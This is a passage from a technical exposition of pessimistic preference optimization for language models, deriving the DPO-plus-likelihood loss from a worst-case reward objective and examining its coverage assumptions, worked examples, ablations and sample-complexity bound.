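The second term is the average reward of a comparison distribution, which corresponds to the baseline policy of the previous section. Zhan and colleagues subtract it because membership in U limits the error in reward differences but not the error in any single reward. Cheng and colleagues had already subtracted a baseline, but for a different purpose, to guarantee safe improvement, so Zhan and colleagues call the resemblance superficial. For the comparison distribution, they recommend the distribution of one of the two responses in each pair, because its average reward is easy to estimate from the dataset.

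If the true reward lies in G and all rewards are between 0 and r_max, then with high probability the loss relative to a comparison policy π_cp is at most of order

C·κ·√(log(|G|/δ)/N).

The coefficient C is based on a ratio of two errors in the reward gap. The numerator is the average error when one response comes from π_cp and the other from π_base, and the denominator is the root-mean-square error on the dataset's pairs. C is the largest value of this ratio over G, or zero if the ratio is never positive. C is zero when π_cp and π_base are the same, which recovers the guarantee that the learned policy is never worse than the baseline.

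The factor κ is the reciprocal of the logistic function's lowest slope. When two rewards are far apart, the better response almost always wins, so the outcomes contain little information about the size of the gap. For r_max = 1, κ is about 5, and for r_max = 5 it is about 150. The number of pairs required grows with κ², so the larger range requires about 875 times as many for the same bound, if nothing else changes.

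Coverage is also harder to achieve when people judge whole responses. If π_cp gives each token 1.1 times the probability it has in the data, a response of 100 tokens is about 14,000 times as likely under π_cp. Zhan and colleagues prove that good coverage at each step isn't enough in general. In some problems with such coverage, no algorithm's loss shrinks as N grows, even if the true reward is a sum of rewards for single steps. But a restricted reward class can generalize across responses and make C much smaller, as in the linear case.

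The maximin step is, in their words, "computationally hard in general". An appendix therefore replaces the restriction to U with a price λ on the preference loss:

max over π of min over r of [J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) + λL(r)].

Zhan and colleagues propose solving this version by alternating gradient steps. The policy samples a response and adjusts its probabilities according to the current reward model's score. The reward model then lowers its score for a response from the policy, raises its score for one from the baseline, and is updated to fit a preference pair. Their theorem concerns the hard set U, so they give no error rate for this version. In 2024, Liu, Lu and colleagues started from an objective of this form plus a KL penalty towards π_ref.

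Confidence sets of this kind remain in use. *OPRIDE* (2026) combines one with pessimistic value estimates to select candidate policies, then requests new comparisons where those policies' values differ most.

### Pessimism with a KL penalty

Zhu and Zhan's guarantees concern average reward without the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, added the penalty while keeping the linear reward. Let π̂ be the exact solution of the KL-penalized problem for an estimated reward r̂. Its loss on the penalized objective, relative to π_cp, is

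E_cp[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] − β·KL(π_cp‖π̂),

where E_cp and E_π̂ are averages over the responses of the two policies. The second term is the overestimate on the learner's own responses, which also caused the greedy learner's trouble in the bandit. The KL penalty contributes a helpful negative term but does not remove the overestimate, so Xiong and colleagues also penalize uncertainty.

The first of the two proposed versions subtracts a multiple of ‖φ̄(π) − v‖_Σ⁻¹ from the value of the whole policy. Because it averages the features first, uncertainties in opposite directions can cancel, which gives the tighter bound of the two. If v is the average feature vector of π_ref, the resulting policy is at least as good as π_ref on the penalized objective, regardless of what the data cover. But this penalty depends on the whole policy, so it does not give each response a score that an ordinary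 reinforcement learning algorithm could use.

The other version penalizes each response separately and uses

r̂(x,y) = r_MLE(x,y) − b·‖φ(x,y) − v‖_Σ⁻¹,

where r_MLE is the maximum-likelihood estimate and b sets the strength of the penalty. The optimal policy again multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r̂/β), so with β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 reduces a response's odds by a factor of about 150. One can give this reward to proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in classical RLHF. Xiong and colleagues also derived a version in the style of DPO.

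Part of this theory could therefore be used with a language model if the features stayed fixed. When all the reward model's layers were being trained, the inner minimization was impractical. Each time the policy changed, the learner would have to search through billions of weights for the reward model that fits the comparisons and is least favourable to the current policy. The alternating method of Zhan and colleagues replaces that search with gradient steps, but it still trains a reward model and a policy against each other, with no guarantee that they reach the maximin solution.

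Zhu and colleagues came close to linking this theory with existing practice. They acknowledge that their algorithm may not be possible to implement directly for neural networks, and suggest regularizing the policy's training instead. Their example is InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model, whose training included terms to keep the policy near the original model and the pretraining data. They say their analysis gives a theoretical reason for such terms, but they don't derive them from the worst-case problem.

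### Likelihood terms before the theory

One of the terms in InstructGPT is a likelihood loss, though it differs from the NLL term. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls the training method PPO-ptx. It adds

γ_ptx·E[log π(text)], averaged over text from the pretraining distribution,

to the KL-penalized reward that PPO maximizes, where γ_ptx is a weight. As *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains, the extra term was meant to repair losses of performance on public language-processing datasets. It does not use the preferred responses, so a model could satisfy it by predicting ordinary text well while those responses became less likely.

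Later methods put the likelihood of a good response into the preference loss itself. Sequence likelihood calibration with human feedback (SLiC-HF), which Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, introduced, has the loss

max(0, m − log π(y⁺|x) + log π(y⁻|x)) − λ log π(y_SFT|x).

The first part of the SLiC-HF loss is zero once the preferred response's log-probability exceeds the other response's by a margin m. The second part is the SFT loss on a target response y_SFT, which need not be the preferred response in the pair. According to *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), this second part is meant to keep the model close to the SFT model, as the KL penalty does in RLHF. On a summarization task, Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC-HF clearly improved on SFT and was competitive with PPO, even when trained on comparisons collected for a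 different model.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, was aimed at the fall in the preferred response's probability. Let ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ be the log ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss is

−log σ(β[ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ − λ·max(0, −ρ⁺)]).

The added penalty applies only if the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference policy. In the earlier example, where the log-probabilities fell from −50 and −52 to −60 and −80, the DPO loss was 0.15. With β = 0.1 and λ = 5, the DPO-Positive loss would be about 3.2. If the log-probabilities had instead moved to −40 and −60, both losses would be 0.15. Unlike the NLL term, this penalty is zero once the preferred response is back at its reference probability.

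*ORPO* (2024), by Hong and colleagues, started from SFT and added a preference term to it. In odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), the loss is

−log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| − λ log σ(log odds(y⁺) − log odds(y⁻)),

where |y⁺| is the number of tokens, odds(y) = p/(1 − p), and p is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. There is no reference policy, and a single training stage replaces SFT followed by preference training. The reasoning also runs in the opposite direction from DPO-Positive. SFT on preferred responses tends to make similar rejected responses more likely too, and the odds-ratio term counteracts this.

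### The ablation in Iterative RPO

The combination of the DPO loss with an NLL term appeared in April 2024, a month before its pessimistic derivation. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used the loss

L_DPO(π) − α·(average of log π(y⁺|x)/|y⁺| over the pairs).

They were trying to improve reasoning, where earlier iterative preference methods had helped little. Their main experiment used Llama-2-70B-chat and GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school math problems. The model wrote 30 solutions for each of about 7,500 training problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known answer, and each preference pair combined a correct solution with an incorrect one. If the model wrote no correct solution, the human-written one could be used instead. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs per iteration.

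After training on these pairs, the next model generated new solutions and the process began again, with the previous model as the new reference policy. Pang and colleagues tried four values of α in the first iteration and settled on 1, with β = 0.1. The first iteration allows a direct comparison with and without the NLL term:

| Training | Starting model | GSM8K test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Llama-2-70B-chat | 55.6% |
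| SFT on preferred solutions | Llama-2-70B-chat | 65.2% |
| DPO | Llama-2-70B-chat | 61.8% |
| DPO | SFT model | 60.3% |
| DPO+NLL | Llama-2-70B-chat | 73.1% |
| DPO+NLL | SFT model | 73.1% |

Starting from the chat model, DPO alone raised accuracy by 6.2 percentage points, SFT alone by 9.6, and DPO with the NLL term by 17.5. The NLL term therefore added 11.3 points to DPO. Running SFT on the same preferred solutions before DPO did not have this effect, so the likelihood loss was useful during preference training itself.

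Pang and colleagues also tracked log-probabilities during training. The preferred solutions became less likely under DPO alone, especially when training started from the SFT model, but more likely with the NLL term. The gap between preferred and rejected solutions widened in every case, so its growth did not distinguish the more accurate models from the less accurate ones. SFT alone raised the probability of rejected solutions almost as much as that of preferred ones, which may explain why it performed worse than the combined loss.

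Three more iterations brought accuracy to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6%. A single iteration with twice as many pairs reached only 74.8%, so most of the second iteration's gain came from updating the model and generating new solutions. Over the full procedure, accuracy also rose from 77.8% to 86.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, and from 12.5% to 20.8% on MATH, a harder mathematics dataset. These before-and-after figures do not isolate the NLL term's contribution.

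The ablation is good evidence that the term helped in this setting, but it doesn't show that pessimism was the reason. Each preferred solution had a verified final answer, so learning to write more solutions like it could raise accuracy directly. Preferences over open-ended responses are noisier, and the preferred response may only be the better of two poor ones.

Explanations for combining DPO with an NLL term have mostly concerned the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) derives the same loss by minimizing the DPO loss subject to a limit on the average NLL of preferred responses, with the weight α as the Lagrange multiplier. In this explanation, DPO widens the margin between the two responses while the NLL term keeps the probability of the preferred response from falling too far. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to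 Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that DPO trains a model to tell good reasoning from bad while the NLL term trains it to produce good reasoning. It also gives a setting for TRL, a widely used training library, that weights the two losses equally. Neither explanation involves errors in an estimated reward or predicts how the weight on the NLL term should change as the dataset grows.

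## The derivation of May 2024: from the worst-case reward to DPO plus a likelihood term

On 26 May 2024, Liu and colleagues posted a derivation, motivated by errors in the reward, of essentially the same loss that Pang and colleagues had used a month earlier. It starts from a maximin problem similar to the one Zhan and colleagues had left in an appendix. Liu and colleagues add a KL penalty, reverse the order of the two optimizations and apply the change of variables from DPO. These steps replace the search for a worst-case reward model, which had made the earlier algorithms impractical, with a likelihood term.

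### The maximin objective

Liu and colleagues look for the policy that solves

max over π of min over r in R of { η·E[r(x,y) − r(x,y₀) − β·KL(π‖π_ref)] + L(r) }.

Here R is the class of candidate reward models, and L(r) is the average preference loss on the N pairs. The expectation runs over prompts x, responses y from the policy π, and responses y₀ from the baseline policy π_base. For each policy, the inner minimization, which theorists call an adversary, finds a reward model under which the policy improves little on the baseline, while L(r) penalizes reward models that fit the comparisons poorly.

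The weight η sets how much preference loss the adversary will accept to reduce the policy's improvement. With η = 0.01, the adversary gains from a change that cuts the improvement by 1 as long as the average preference loss rises by less than 0.01. That is a small rise, since a model that scores every response alike has a loss of only 0.69. The adversary therefore has little room to change rewards that many comparisons bear on. It can lower the reward of a response that appears in no pair without raising the loss, unless the reward class ties that response to others. As η approaches zero, only the best-fitting reward models remain, and the adversary picks the one least favourable to the policy.

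The KL penalty doesn't depend on r, so it doesn't affect which reward model is worst for a given policy. Xiong and colleagues had included the penalty in their measure of success, but Liu and colleagues measure success by the true average reward J(π) alone and use the penalty only in the algorithm. They need it later because it gives the best policy for each reward model a closed form and makes that policy unique.

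Comparisons can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a prompt, so the adversary could otherwise lower that constant without worsening the fit. Subtracting the baseline's reward cancels the constant, which makes the objective a form of relative pessimism.

The theory allows any π_base that the data cover. Liu and colleagues use the distribution of preferred responses and mention the initial model's responses as an alternative. They point out in a poster on the paper that using the preferred responses requires no extra computation, because DPO already calculates their log-probabilities.

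### Exchanging the maximum and the minimum

In the maximin problem, every change to the policy calls for a new worst-case reward model. The reverse order is more convenient:

min over r in R of max over π of the same expression.

Now the reward model is chosen first, and the policy can be chosen to suit it, so the value is at least as high as before. The two values are equal if the problem meets the conditions of Fan's 1953 minimax theorem.

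The conditions on the policies are mild. Liu and colleagues allow every policy that gives positive probability only to responses that have positive probability under π_ref. Mixing two such policies gives another, so the set is convex. The objective is concave in π because the expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities and the negative KL divergence is concave.

The reward class R has to satisfy stronger conditions. It must be compact, which roughly means closed and bounded, so that a worst-case model exists and is not merely approached. The objective, written φ(π,r), must also be "convex-like" in r. This means that for any two reward models r₁ and r₂ in R and any weight t between 0 and 1, R contains a third model r₃ such that

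φ(π,r₃) ≤ t·φ(π,r₁) + (1 − t)·φ(π,r₂) for every policy π.

The same r₃ has to work for all policies at once. If R is convex, the weighted average t·r₁ + (1 − t)·r₂ meets this requirement, because the expected reward is linear in r and the preference loss is convex in r. Linear reward models with bounded weights form a convex class. The reward functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent generally do not, and this became the main objection to the derivation in July 2024.

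The earlier two-armed bandit illustrates the exchange, leaving out the data, the baseline and the KL penalty. One reward model gives the arms rewards of 1 and 0, and the other gives 0 and 1. If R contains only these two models, a policy that moves first can guarantee only 0.5, by splitting evenly between the arms, but a policy that moves second earns 1. If R also contains all mixtures of the two, the adversary can choose rewards of 0.5 and 0.5, and the policy can guarantee 0.5 in either order.

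Equal values are not enough, because the learner needs a policy that solves the maximin problem, and a best response to the least favourable mixture may not. Without a KL penalty, when both arms have a reward of 0.5, every policy is a best response, including the one that always chooses the first arm and has a worst case of 0. The KL penalty breaks this tie. Suppose the reference policy chooses the arms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and β = 0.1. The least favourable mixture now gives rewards of about 0.43 and 0.57, and the only optimal policy for those rewards is the even split, which also solves the maximin problem.

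The general proof follows the same pattern. Let π̂ solve the maximin problem and r̂ the reversed one. Because the two values agree, π̂ is a best response to r̂. The KL-penalized problem has exactly one best response to any reward model r, the closed-form policy π_r, so π̂ equals π_r̂ on every prompt that can occur. One can therefore solve for a single pessimistic reward model and then take its ordinary RLHF policy.

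### Substituting the policy for the reward

With the order reversed, the inner maximum has a known value. For a fixed r, the best KL-penalized reward that any policy can attain on prompt x is β log Z_r(x), where Z_r is the normalizer of π_r. The problem becomes

min over r in R of { η·E[β log Z_r(x) − r(x,y₀)] + L(r) }.

This still contains the normalizer, a sum over every possible response. The formula behind DPO expresses the reward of y₀ as β log(π_r(y₀|x)/π_ref(y₀|x)) + β log Z_r(x). Substituting it gives

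β log Z_r(x) − r(x,y₀) = −β log π_r(y₀|x) + β log π_ref(y₀|x).

The normalizer cancels between the two responses of a pair, as in DPO, and also between the best attainable value and the reward of the baseline's response. The last term is the same for all reward models, so it can be dropped.

The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss. Since r now enters only through π_r, one can minimize over the policy directly:

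L_DPO(π) + ηβ·E[−log π(y₀|x)].

If the baseline consists of the preferred responses, their average over the dataset estimates the expectation, and the result is

L_DPO(π) + ηβ·L_NLL(π).

This is the DPO+NLL loss with weight ηβ on the NLL term, so halving β at a fixed η also halves that weight. The final step replaces a search over reward models with a search over the language model's parameters. The two searches give the same result if the policies the language model can represent are exactly the optimal policies of the reward models in R.

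### The likelihood term as a value gap

Rearranging the identity shows how a term without a reward in it can guard against a wrong reward:

−β log π_r(y₀|x) = β log Z_r(x) − r(x,y₀) − β log π_ref(y₀|x).

The right-hand side is the best attainable KL-penalized value under r, minus the reward of the baseline's response y₀, plus a constant. If the best attainable value is much higher than the reward of y₀, the optimal policy moves its probability to other responses and y₀ becomes unlikely. A lower log-probability for the preferred response therefore means that the reward model predicts a larger improvement over it. The NLL term penalizes reward models that predict large improvements.

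Averaged over the baseline's responses, the gap between the best attainable value and the baseline's reward equals

β·[KL(π_base‖π_r) − KL(π_base‖π_ref)].

It is smallest when π_r is the baseline policy. So once we identify each reward model with its optimal policy, penalizing a large predicted improvement is the same operation as imitating the baseline.

The derivative of the gap for prompt x with respect to r(x,y) is π_r(y|x) − π_base(y|x). Minimizing the gap therefore lowers the reward of responses that π_r gives more often than the baseline, and raises the reward of those the baseline gives more often. The preference loss counteracts these changes where they contradict the comparisons. For a response absent from both the comparisons and the baseline, the derivative is π_r(y|x), which is always positive, so the reward falls until the reward class allows no further decrease.

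Raising the baseline's own reward is still pessimistic, because only differences in reward matter. If the baseline always gives the same response to a prompt, adding 1 to that response's reward is equivalent to subtracting 1 from all the others. The choice of baseline still matters, because the penalty discourages responses that differ too far from the preferred one, even when the preferred one is poor. The penalty also applies to familiar responses that are better than the baseline, so the comparisons must provide enough evidence to outweigh it, which is easier when η is small.

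### Three responses worked through

We can now completely solve the earlier example with responses a, b and c. The true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, the reference probabilities are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and a was preferred to b in the only comparison. Liu and colleagues adapted the example from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024). In the original, the reference policy never gives the third response, so the KL penalty keeps PPO from giving it, but the DPO loss allows it. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) repeats the original example to show that DPO has strictly more solutions than RLHF, and concludes that DPO should not be used when the preference data cover the possible answers poorly. In the adapted version, c has a reference probability of 0.1, so an overestimated reward for c can mislead classical RLHF too.

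The DPO loss here depends only on the ratio of π(b) to π(a). Any ratio is compatible with any probability of c below 1, so the loss does not determine how probability is split between a and c, throughout training as well as at its minimum. The even split that Liu and colleagues use as an illustration corresponds to an estimated reward about 0.15 higher for c than for a.

To see the same freedom in terms of rewards, fix β = 0.1, r(a) = 1 and r(b) = 0.5, and vary only r(c):

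| r(c) | Preference loss | π(a) | π(c) | NLL of a | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.474 | 0.993 | 0.00001 | 0.007 | 0.997 |
| 1 | 0.474 | 0.814 | 0.18 | 0.206 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.474 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 | 8.5 | 0.0002 |

The preference loss is the same in every row because c was never compared, but the policies differ greatly. When the reward model mistakenly rates c as highly as a, the optimal policy gives c 18% of the time and loses about 0.18 in true average reward. When the reward model rates c even higher, the policy almost always gives c, the worst response.

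The NLL of a differs across the three cases. For r(c) = 1, the best attainable value is 0.941. Subtracting the reward of a and adding the constant gives 0.941 − 1 + 0.080 = 0.021, which is β times 0.206, consistent with the identity. For r(c) = 0, the same sum is about 0.0007. Because the preference loss is the same in all three cases, any positive η favours r(c) = 0 over the other two values.

We can also check the exchange of maximum and minimum by hand here. Suppose each reward can be anything from 0 to 1. For any policy, raising r(a) and lowering r(b) both improve the fit to the comparison, and neither increases the policy's improvement over always answering a. Lowering r(c) doesn't affect the fit, and it doesn't increase that improvement either. So r(a) = 1 and r(b) = r(c) = 0 are the worst rewards for every policy, and the order of the maximum and minimum doesn't matter. The optimal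 policy for these rewards answers a about 99.99% of the time.

Liu and colleagues give the solution as exactly 1, 0 and 0. A policy with those probabilities would need an infinite reward gap, so training with unbounded rewards can only approach that policy. The compactness condition excludes this situation.

The adversary also underestimates b, whose true reward is 0.5. That does no harm here because a is better. But b would win 38% of such comparisons with a. When it did, the NLL term would still rule out c, but the policy would settle on b and earn 0.5. Imitating the preferred response guards against responses that nobody compared, but not against a comparison that the worse response won. The learner also couldn't discover that c was excellent if its true reward were 2.

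### How the two gradients differ

The gradients show what the NLL term changes during training. For one preference pair, let

w = σ(r̂(x,y⁻) − r̂(x,y⁺)),

where r̂ is the implicit reward. This weight is 0.5 when the implicit rewards are equal and approaches zero as the preferred response pulls ahead. A gradient step on the DPO loss moves the parameters in the direction

βw·[∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x)].

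With the NLL term, the direction becomes

β·[(w + η)·∇log π(y⁺|x) − w·∇log π(y⁻|x)].

Liu and colleagues use this comparison to explain why the KL penalty built into DPO does not prevent overoptimization. Changing β alters the size of the step for a pair but not its direction, whereas η adds weight to the preferred response alone. This contrast is exact only for a single pair. Across a dataset, β changes w by different amounts for different pairs, so it can also change the direction of the total gradient.

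The extra weight from the NLL term has its largest relative effect on pairs that DPO has already learned to rank correctly by a wide margin, because the DPO gradient on both responses is small there. With η = 0.01, consider the earlier pair whose margin grew to 1.8 while both responses became less likely. Its w is about 0.14, so the NLL term raises the coefficient on the preferred response only from about 0.14 to 0.15. At a margin of 4.6, w is about 0.01, and the NLL term doubles the coefficient. Beyond that margin, the NLL term contributes more than half of the coefficient.

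In the three-response example, let each response have its own adjustable score, or logit, which a softmax converts into probabilities. The DPO gradient raises the logit of a and lowers that of b by the same amount, but leaves the logit of c unchanged. The NLL term does lower the logit of c, at a rate proportional to π(c).

This calculation also limits what the example can prove. With separate logits, DPO reduces the probability of c because the probability of a rises and the probabilities must sum to one. By the time training from the reference policy has produced an implicit reward gap of 0.5 between a and b, π(c) has fallen from 0.1 to about 0.018. The even split between a and c minimizes the DPO loss, but gradient descent would not find it with separate logits. In a neural network, all responses share parameters, so updates for a and b also move the logit of c, possibly upward, and the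 DPO loss does not correct this. The example shows that the loss leaves c undetermined, but how often real training ends at a bad solution is an empirical question.

### A second route through calibrated rewards

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, arrived at the same loss in the same month. They started from reward-biased maximum likelihood, a method for online learning whose origins they trace to work from 1982. It adds to the estimation loss a term for the value that the estimated reward promises. For a fixed dataset, they propose

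min over r of { ℓ(r) + α·J*(r) },

where ℓ(r) is the preference loss summed over the pairs and J*(r) is the best KL-penalized value attainable under r, averaged over prompts. The second term favours reward models that promise less.

The undetermined constant is a problem here too, since lowering every reward by the same amount reduces J*(r) without changing ℓ(r). Mei and colleagues calibrate the rewards instead of subtracting a baseline. They fix a calibration policy π_cal and consider only reward models whose average reward under π_cal is zero. This doesn't rule out any set of preference predictions, because any reward model can be shifted to satisfy the condition without changing its predictions.

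For every response y, the quantity r(x,y) − β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) has the same value, β log Z_r(x). One can therefore average it over responses from π_cal instead of π_r. The calibrated reward then averages to zero, which leaves

J*(r) = −β·E[log π_r(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)], with y drawn from π_cal.

Substituting policies for rewards gives the summed DPO loss plus αβ times the negative log-likelihood of responses from the calibration policy π_cal, which has the same role as π_base. Under a calibrated reward, the baseline's average reward is zero, so subtracting it changes nothing. Mei and colleagues call the algorithm of Liu and colleagues concurrent work and describe it as the same as theirs except for the calibration policy.

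If π_cal is the reference policy, the added term equals KL(π_ref‖π) up to a constant, whereas the usual RLHF penalty is KL(π‖π_ref). If π_cal is the distribution of preferred answers, the added term is the NLL term, and Mei and colleagues note the similarity to DPO-Positive. They also repeat the derivation with a reward for each token and get the same loss, because a response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

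The weights in the two papers look different because Mei and colleagues sum the preference loss while Liu and colleagues average it. Dividing the summed objective by N gives a weight of αβ/N on the NLL term. Setting this equal to ηβ gives

α = ηN.

Mei and colleagues set α = √N for their guarantee, which corresponds to η = 1/√N. With 10,000 pairs, α is 100 and η is 0.01. If β = 0.1, the NLL term has a weight of 0.001 relative to the average DPO loss. Pang and colleagues also use α, but for the entire weight on their length-normalized NLL term, so its counterpart here is ηβ.

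### Reversing the sign to explore

When the learner can collect new comparisons, Mei and colleagues reverse the sign of the J* term and minimize ℓ(r) − α·J*(r). The estimate then favors reward models with a higher J*(r). In each round, the current policy writes two answers to a new prompt, a person or model compares them, and the learner refits the policy to all the comparisons so far. The likelihood term also changes sign, so training pushes the policy away from π_cal instead of towards it.

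An overestimate is less harmful in this setting because it leads the policy to collect data that can correct it. In the three-response example, a reward of 1 for c would lead the policy to give c 18% of the time, and new comparisons would soon show that c is worse than a. For linear rewards, Mei and colleagues prove that the total loss over T rounds grows roughly as √T, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

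It is disputed whether this bonus encourages exploration. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) presents a proof that existing bonuses of this kind can fail to produce optimism when the objective includes a KL penalty. One possible reason comes from the derivative of the value gap. With the sign reversed, the bonus raises a response's reward at a rate proportional to π_r(y|x) − π_cal(y|x). It therefore favours responses that the policy already gives more often than the calibration policy does, whether or not their rewards are uncertain, and can lower the rewards of responses that the policy gives less often. This criticism applies to the online version, not to the pessimistic sign used for fixed datasets.

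### An uncertainty set whose size depends on the policy

Mei and colleagues also connect their loss to the older form of pessimism, in which the learner considers only reward models that fit the data almost as well as the best one. Their objective is convex in the reward model and strongly concave in the policy, so its solution is a saddle point: neither the reward model nor the policy can do better by changing alone. The policy therefore also solves

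max over π of min over r of { J_r(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + ℓ(r)/α }.

Since ℓ(r)/α equals L(r)/η, this is the maximin objective of Liu and colleagues for calibrated rewards, divided by η. Mei and colleagues then replace the price on misfit with a restriction. For each policy, the inner minimum runs over the set

U(π) = {r : ℓ(r) ≤ ℓ_min + δ(π,α)},

where ℓ_min is the lowest attainable loss, and the radius δ depends on the policy as well as on α. They conclude that the method carries out the usual form of pessimism without estimating uncertainty explicitly.

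The soft objective includes both the policy's reward and the adversary's misfit, while the restricted version includes only the reward. The two select the same policy only if the radius gives each policy the same worst-case score under both, apart from a shared constant. In the earlier bandit with squared-error loss, the right radius is a quarter of the extra loss that the soft adversary incurs. Using the full extra loss would double the penalty on every policy.

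A standard uncertainty set has one radius, chosen so that the set contains the true reward with high probability. With a fixed α, the radius instead grows as the policy moves away from the data. In the same bandit, this radius is proportional to the coverage penalty derived earlier.

The radius is zero for the baseline policy, because its improvement over itself is zero under every reward model, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing a model that fits the data less well. Policies close to the baseline have small sets, which may well exclude the true reward, because the true reward usually fits a finite sample slightly worse than the best-fitting model. The older argument therefore does not carry over directly, since it relies on the true reward being in the set to make the minimum a lower bound on the policy's true value. A guarantee for the soft objective has to account for the true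 reward's misfit as a separate source of error.

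## The sample-complexity guarantee and the coverage it needs

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for the soft objective that includes this extra source of error. It bounds J(π_cp) − J(π̂), the gap in true average reward between a comparison policy π_cp and the learned policy π̂, without the KL penalty. The gap shrinks as 1/√N, and the data need to cover only π_cp and the baseline policy. But the constants are so large that the bound is not very informative for datasets of ordinary size.

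### The statement

The theorem assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the true reward r* belongs to the class of candidate reward models, and that every reward in the class lies between 0 and a limit r_max.

The class may be infinite, so its size enters through a covering number 𝒩. This is the smallest number of reward models such that every model in the class differs from one of them by at most ε on every prompt and response. The theorem requires 𝒩 to be finite for ε = 1/(6(1 + e^r_max)N). If δ is the allowed probability of failure, the measure of complexity is

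ι = √(log(𝒩/δ)).

Coverage again concerns errors in reward gaps. For a reward model r and two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let

e_r(x,y,y′) = [r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′)] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)].

The coverage coefficient, which Liu and colleagues take from Zhan and colleagues, is

C = max over r of E[e_r(x,y,y₀)] / √(E_D[e_r(x,y,y′)²]),

or zero if this ratio is never positive. In the numerator, y comes from π_cp and y₀ from π_base. In the denominator, both responses come from a pair in the dataset. A small C means that any reward model with accurate gaps on the dataset's pairs can't greatly underestimate how much π_cp improves on the baseline.

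Finally, let K = (1 + e^r_max)², and set the weights to

η = √24·ι/(K√N) and β = 1/√N.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ (√6/4)·K·(C² + 1)·ι/√N + KL(π_cp‖π_ref)/√N.

The KL divergence is averaged over prompts, and π_cp must give only responses that π_ref can also give. Under the convexity condition on the reward class, the same bound holds for the reversed problem that yields the DPO+NLL loss. The NLL term's weight is ηβ, which under the theorem shrinks roughly as 1/N as the dataset grows.

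### The proof

Let A_r(π) be the average reward of π minus that of the baseline, according to reward model r. Dividing the maximin objective by η gives each policy the score

V(π) = min over r of [A_r(π) − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + L(r)/η],

and π̂ is the policy with the highest score. Adding and subtracting V(π̂) splits the loss into three parts:

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) = [A_r*(π_cp) − β·KL(π_cp‖π_ref) − V(π̂)]
+ [V(π̂) − A_r*(π̂) + β·KL(π̂‖π_ref)]
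+ β·[KL(π_cp‖π_ref) − KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

Since π̂ maximizes V, one can replace V(π̂) in the top line by the lower value V(π_cp). That line is then at most the maximum over r of A_r*(π_cp) − A_r(π_cp) − L(r)/η. In the middle line, V(π̂) is a minimum over a class that contains r*, so the line is at most L(r*)/η. The bottom line is at most β·KL(π_cp‖π_ref), because a KL divergence is never negative. Together, these give

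J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ max over r of {A_r*(π_cp) − A_r(π_cp) + [L(r*) − L(r)]/η} + β·KL(π_cp‖π_ref).

The learned policy no longer appears on the right-hand side, so the data doesn't need to cover it. The right-hand side can be large only if a reward model underestimates the advantage of π_cp while still fitting the comparisons well.

The next step limits how well a wrong reward model can fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every r in the class satisfies

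L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2·E_D[H²] + 3ι²/N,

where H² is the squared Hellinger distance between the preference probabilities under r* and r. For probabilities p and q over the two possible outcomes, it is half the sum of (√p − √q)². It is 0 when the two models agree and 1 when each is certain of the opposite outcome. By this inequality, no model's loss falls below that of the true reward by more than 3ι²/N, which is 0.005 for ι = 10 and N = 60,000.

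The proof then turns errors in probability into errors in reward. Reward gaps lie between −r_max and r_max, where the slope of the logistic function is at least 1/K. An error of e in a gap therefore changes the predicted probability by at least |e|/K. Let Δ be the root-mean-square gap error on the dataset's pairs. Liu and colleagues bound H² from below by the squared change in probability, which gives

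L(r*) − L(r) ≤ −2Δ²/K² + 3ι²/N.

By the definition of C, the advantage of π_cp is underestimated by at most CΔ. The loss is therefore at most the largest value of

CΔ − 2Δ²/(ηK²) + 3ι²/(ηN) + β·KL(π_cp‖π_ref).

Completing the square in Δ shows that the first two terms never exceed C²ηK²/8, whatever the size of the error. This leaves

J(π_cp) − J(π̂) ≤ C²ηK²/8 + 3ι²/(ηN) + β·KL(π_cp‖π_ref).

A larger η increases the coverage term and reduces the term for the true reward's misfit. The theorem's η makes the two terms equal when C = 1, and substituting it gives the stated bound. The appendix omits the factor 1/K from η, which would make the coverage term grow as K² instead of K, so the stated bound requires the theorem's η.

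Two constants in the proof also need adjusting. The squared Hellinger distance is only guaranteed to be at least half the squared change in probability. But the lowest slope of the logistic function is e^r_max/K, which is higher than the 1/K the proof uses. With both adjustments, the stated bound still holds if r_max is at least about 0.35.

### How large the bound is

The table assumes 60,000 pairs, roughly the number of prompts in UltraFeedback, with C = 1 and ι = 10, and leaves out the KL term. Its last column uses the exact slope and the corrected Hellinger inequality, with η adjusted to match.

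| r_max | K | Bound in the theorem | Bound with the exact slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 5 | about 22,300 | about 1,100 | about 11 |
| 10 | about 485 million | about 24 million | about 1,600 |

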